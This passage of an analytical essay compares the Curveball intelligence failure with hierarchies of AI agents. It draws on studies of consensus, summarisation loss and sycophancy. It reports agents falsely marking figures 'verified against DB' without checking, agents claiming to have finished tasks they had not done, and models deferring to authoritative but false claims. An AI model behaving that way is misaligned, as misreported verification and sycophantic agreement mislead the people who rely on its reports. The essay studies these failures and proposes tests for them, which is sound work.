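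Agreement among AI agents may deserve even less weight than agreement among people. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gave agents the starting answers of people who had discussed a logic puzzle in groups. In the 45 groups where everyone had spoken, the people reached full agreement 51% of the time, compared with 85% for agents without reasoning and 96% for agents with it. When Shao disguised the puzzle so that the model could not recall the standard answer, the reasoning agents agreed on a wrong answer in 74% of all groups. These figures come from one model, though a second also agreed more often than people did.

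### A test for hierarchies with tools

Some evidence suggests that the right kind of review helps. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 configurations with equal computing budgets and found that agents working separately, with nobody checking their output, amplified errors 17.2 times. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives that study's figure for groups with a central coordinator as 4.4 times. Xie and colleagues built a filter that compares each new claim with confirmed ones and looks up outside evidence for doubtful ones. It kept the final result clean in at least 89% of runs. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) combined outside checking with other measures. This defence cut the average number of new unsupported claims that each existing one produced from 1.08 to 0.81, which is low enough for such claims to die out.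 Both defences combined several measures, so it is hard to tell how much the outside checks helped.

An experiment could isolate that. In the example of the hospital that asks a hierarchy of agents whether a pump is reliable, researchers would plant one false complaint among the documents that a research agent collects. A second research agent would have a reason to doubt whoever wrote the complaint, and only the lead agent would know how much of the answer depends on the complaint. The researchers would then compare three versions: one with no reviewer, one with a reviewer that reads the other agents' reports, and one with a reviewer that can also look up the hospital's maintenance records. They should use current models with their normal reasoning settings.

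Krishnamaneni and Kurni recommend holding tasks, tools and model access fixed in such comparisons, and including a single agent with the same budget. So the reviewer without the records should have an equally powerful tool that doesn't help with this question, and a plain vote among equally exposed agents should be another baseline. Half the runs should use a true complaint, because otherwise a reviewer that rejects everything would look excellent. The researchers should record the final answer, how confident it sounds, and whether the reviewer opened the records.

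If the two studies differ for the reason suggested above, the reviewer without the records should mostly make the hierarchy more cautious, and the reviewer with them should make it more accurate. If both did equally well, careful reading would be enough, which would count against the idea that the estimate's reviewers needed their own evidence. The reviewer with the records might also find no sign of the fault in them and decide that the hospital had failed to log it, much as WINPAC's analysts reasoned about the wall.

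## Where the comparison with AI agents fails

Like the 2002 agencies, a hierarchy of AI agents can relay a claim several times without anyone checking it. That similarity is important, but the two differ in many other ways. Some of these differences should make agents safer than the agencies were, and others leave them more exposed.

### Going back to the source

American officers could not question Curveball until March 2004, and before the war they could not get transcripts of his interviews. An agent that receives a summary can often open the original document in seconds and see whether a colleague has turned "suggests" into "we know". The agencies could also have checked later wording against their own cautious paper of December 2000, but the wording still grew firmer.

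An agent that rereads a document can confirm what the source wrote but not whether it is true. Agents have a much bigger advantage when they can look up the answer directly, such as a count in a database or the contents of a file.

Even then, agents have to look. Failure-First, an AI safety research project, reports on its website that a group of its agents did not. The agents kept the project's statistics in a shared file, which listed 17,311 test results as graded by a language model and only 220 as still waiting. When a human operator finally queried the database, it contained 10,944 graded results and 6,342 ungraded ones.

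One agent after another had updated the file, adding phrases such as "verified against DB" and a new "Last verified" date while copying the old number. In at least one case, an agent "verified" the number by checking that it matched a second file, but earlier agents had filled in that file from the first, so both numbers came from the same unchecked source. The Commission had warned about this kind of circular reporting between intelligence services.

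This is a first-hand account, and the operator's query is good evidence that the number was wrong. But it is weak evidence about agents in general, because it is a single case that the project published itself, with no date or named author, on a page that also advertises its commercial services. Failure-First did not identify the session in which the wrong number first appeared. An early agent may have entered roughly the total number of results, graded and ungraded, instead of the graded count, since 17,311 is only 25 more than the true total. Failure-First doesn't suggest this explanation.

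*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, offers some support. It describes two weeks in February 2026 when twenty researchers tried to break agents that had e-mail accounts, files and control of their own computers. Several times, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed it had not.

Being able to check a source makes agents safer only if something forces them to check it. Failure-First recommends that an agent should have to query the database before marking a number as verified, and that the mark should expire after a while. Under a rule like the first, the agencies could not have written "deemed credible", because the Germans would not let them meet Curveball.

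### Why the details disappear

In 2002, people often withheld details on purpose, to protect a source or to keep messages within one agency. AI agents usually lose details because each one has to shorten what it receives.

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) measured how much detail disappears as AI agents pass a story along. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash a 195-word news story about a city renovating its libraries and asked it to share the important parts with the next agent. A fresh copy of the model did the same with the result, and so on for 100 steps. Across 100 chains, an average of 8.8 of the story's 26 marked details survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The chains tended to keep names and places but lose hedges, quotations and attributions.

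A related experiment started with texts that expressed different degrees of certainty, and all of them drifted towards moderate confidence. Curveball's claim, by contrast, only got firmer. A chain like the one in that experiment might have strengthened "we cannot confirm", but it might also have toned down Powell's "There can be no doubt".

Few real systems pass a text through 100 agents, and nobody had told these agents to keep the sources. A designer can add that instruction or give the source its own field, and naming the source doesn't endanger an informant. In this respect, agents are easier to fix than the agencies were. But some agents will handle confidential material, such as patients' records, and then secrecy becomes a problem again.

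But information lost in summarising is also harder to notice. The Americans at least knew that the Germans were holding back the transcripts, whereas a smooth summary gives no sign that anything is missing. When Ghafouri and Ferrara showed people texts that had been through the whole chain, the readers found them more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer of the facts correctly.

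### People and models with the same text

Ghafouri and Ferrara didn't test chains of people, so their results can't show whether people would have done better. A few other studies have given people and models the same material.

*Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* (Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues, 2024) is the study closest to a chain. Three people in turn retold each of 116 short stories, and ChatGPT then retold the same stories three times under the same instructions. At each step, about 55–60% of the concepts in the human versions were new. ChatGPT shortened the stories sharply in the first retelling and changed little after that.

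One of the stories is about a lonely old man whose wife is often away looking after a grandchild. He likes to talk politics with the neighbours, who tell him they have work to do. By the third human retelling, the husband and wife fight about politics and she prefers to be with the grandson, though nobody quarrels in the original. ChatGPT stayed much closer to the story, but it reported that the neighbours declined "due to work" and left out what made it clear in the original that this was an excuse.

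The comparison favours ChatGPT, because it had access to the text while the people had to retell the story from memory. Intelligence analysts could reread their documents, so they were more like ChatGPT in this respect. The version of ChatGPT tested was an early one.

When experts and models can both consult the text, the experts seem to do better, at least against older models. Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries of 100 medical articles by three models with those by the expert writers of a doctors' digest. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the original articles to state broad conclusions. The models' odds of stating one were nearly five times the experts', but a ratio of odds makes the gap sound larger than it is. If experts drew a broad conclusion in 25% of their summaries, for example, the models would do so in about 62% of theirs.

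Those experts were writing carefully for other experts. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that a university press officer, who has a reason to make findings sound exciting, might do worse. An analyst writing a short article for the president may fall somewhere between the two.

A smaller study, *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), found less of a gap. The specialists' summaries scored slightly better overall than those of three models, but not on every measure. Other specialists were also divided, with 52% preferring the human summary. Anthropic's Sonnet did about as well as the humans, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 scored significantly lower on three measures.

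People and models may also favour the same kinds of content. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave ChatGPT material from earlier experiments on people. Like the people, it kept negative and threatening information better than other content. Both would probably keep a claim about germ factories on trucks when passing it on.

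On this evidence, models invent less than people when they retell a story, but some overstate research findings more than careful experts do. None of these studies compared a chain of trained analysts with a chain of current agents on the same intelligence report, which would be the most relevant test.

### Who makes the claim up

Curveball lied, probably to stay in Germany. A collector who suspects a lie can ask what the informant wants and whether he ever had the access he claims. Those questions are little use when a language model has invented the claim, since there may be no informant and no motive.

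AI agents are more exposed to false claims than the 2002 estimate was, because a false claim can enter at any stage of their work, including the final review. In 2002, most of the false information came in at the beginning, from a few informants. The drawings of the trucks may have been an exception.

A model's inventions can be easier to catch than Curveball's. If a model makes up a citation, a program can search for the document and find nothing. Curveball mixed his inventions with facts, so checking the facts would have made him look more honest. A designer can also ask the model the same question again and compare the answers, which helps catch random errors but not a mistake the model makes every time.

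Agents also read what people write, so people can still lie to them. *DLawBench* (2026) tests models that act as lawyers and interview a client. Some accepted the client's version of events without checking it, then used their knowledge of the law to build a professional-looking case on it. WINPAC's analysts did much the same when they used their technical knowledge to build on Curveball's unverified claims.

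The benchmark can detect this because it separately scores how much of the client's story the model recorded and how well it corrected the disputed parts against the court record. A high first score with a low second score suggests that the model recorded the story well but accepted too much of it as true.

### Careers and deference

The people who handled Curveball's reports had careers to think about, and those at WINPAC could hurt theirs by doubting him. AI agents don't have careers, but training can leave them inclined to agree with whoever is asking.

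Becker and colleagues describe an example from digital forensics, which Trivedi published in *When the Tool Agrees with You* (2026). Windows can record when someone last opened a file. Trivedi showed language models an examiner's interpretation of such records that relied on the unsupported premise that Windows 10 stops updating them by default. The models had enough knowledge of Windows to object, but most confirmed the interpretation. A court could then hear that an AI system had checked the examiner's opinion, when the system had only agreed with it.

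*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models gave way more readily to a claim of authority than to an ordinary user's opinion, and more readily on questions with no single right answer. Letting a model reason before answering usually made it less likely to give way. But in some cases, a model that had answered independently without reasoning gave way when it reasoned first.

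It is unclear whether more capable models will be harder to mislead. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) tested models on legal and medical questions with false but authoritative-looking material, and found that the larger models were easier to mislead. As the misleading material increased, accuracy fell from 35.7% to 14.8% on the legal questions and from 65.2% to 50.5% on the medical ones. *BrokenMath* (2025), which tests whether models will "prove" false theorems, found that more capable models tended to do so less often, with a correlation of −0.62 across ten models.

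The difference may exist because a good mathematician can test a theorem by working through it, while a lawyer often has to rely on a document for what the law says. If so, greater ability helps mainly when the model has some way to check the claim. An official reading about Curveball's trucks was in a position closer to the lawyer's.

Researchers also disagree about where the deference comes from. A common explanation is that developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer answers that agree with them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found an earlier cause in SmolLM3, a small open model. Before its developers trained it on example answers, 19% of its answers to open-ended questions validated the user. Afterward, 81% did. Preference training came later, and the figure for the finished model was 74%. Agents may also learn to defer to one another. According to Anderson,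 in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent contributed to their deference to other agents.

Because AI agents defer to users, they are probably more exposed to pressure to agree than the agencies were. Whatever political pressure the analysts felt, the CIA's operations officers had their own loyalties and were willing to fight with WINPAC, so someone argued against Curveball in December 2002. Ten copies of an agreeable model might not argue at all. Nobody could have hidden the administration's opinion of Iraq from the CIA, but a designer can hide the user's opinion from the agents that do the research.

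### Records and second attempts

Much of the Curveball story depends on what people remembered two or three years later, and Tenet withheld the drafts that might have filled some of the gaps. It is also impossible to redo the 2002 estimate with the fabrication notice attached to the Iraqi major's report and see whether the result changes.

A system of agents can save every message, and researchers can rerun a task with one thing changed, as they did in the experiments on chains and groups. Shapira and colleagues published the raw logs of their agents' conversations, so readers can check their account of an incident.

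This is probably the clearest advantage agents have, but it has limits. A log is useful only if somebody reads it. Failure-First had a full history of its files but did not establish which session introduced the wrong number. A log also shows what an agent wrote, which may not explain why it accepted a claim. Repeating a run may not give the same result, because a model's answers vary and companies replace models. The designer therefore has to run each version many times and compare the averages.

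Good records also don't help the person who acts on the first wrong answer, only the next user, and only if somebody notices the mistake.

### Tasks with a test

Someone who asks agents to write a program can run it and see whether it works. Nobody could test the estimate that way before the war. The real test was the search of Iraq, which came after the decision the estimate was supposed to inform.

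Agents are therefore much safer than the 2002 agencies on tasks where a quick and reliable test exists, because a false claim will often cause a visible failure. If an agent wrongly reports that some software accepts dates in a certain format, a program that relies on that report will probably crash the same day. On other tasks, agents have little or no advantage. For example, a hospital that rejects a good pump because of one false complaint may never discover the mistake, since it will not own the pump.

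The lack of a test also makes the other weaknesses worse. Models defer more on questions with no single right answer, which are often the ones nobody can test. A designer who has seen agents do well at programming should be careful about trusting them as much with a forecast or a judgment about someone's intentions.

### A case people remember because it failed

The Curveball case couldn't show how often intelligence agencies or AI agents go wrong, even if the two were alike in every way described so far. People study it because it ended in a war and a fruitless search for weapons. If a colleague had exposed Curveball in 2001, there would have been no commission and probably no public record.

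Suppose one intelligence service lets through one false claim in every thousand it handles, and another lets through one in ten. Over enough years, each may produce a disaster that everybody remembers, and the two disasters could look very similar. To tell the services apart, we would need to know about the claims they checked properly, and hardly anyone writes about those. The American agencies had at least one partial success at the same time as the estimate, when their analysts refused to endorse the claim that Iraq and al-Qaida were close partners, but it is much less famous.

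Adding more well-known failures does not solve the problem. Failure-First compares its agents' mistake to the auditing of Enron, the credit ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis and the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. These examples suggest that people in many fields rely on checks that nobody has made, but they can't show how common this is, because all of them were chosen as failures.

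Reports of agents' failures have the same bias. Failure-First wrote about its statistics after finding a large error in them. Shapira and colleagues asked their participants to cause trouble, and say they were not trying to estimate how often agents fail. The laboratory experiments give rates, but for tasks that researchers designed to reveal a particular fault. Comparing these figures with the Curveball case therefore cannot show whether agents are more or less reliable than intelligence officers.

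A fair comparison would need a random sample of ordinary work from both, including the reports that turned out to be right. Historians could choose fifty old estimates at random and trace their main claims back to the original sources, if the agencies opened their files. The same study of agents would be far easier, because their operators can keep the files. If an operator checked 300 randomly chosen runs and found no laundered claims, that would be fairly good evidence that the rate was below 1%, because at a true rate of 1% the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The operator would have to trace each claim to something outside the chain, or a case like the one at Failure-First would pass as a success.
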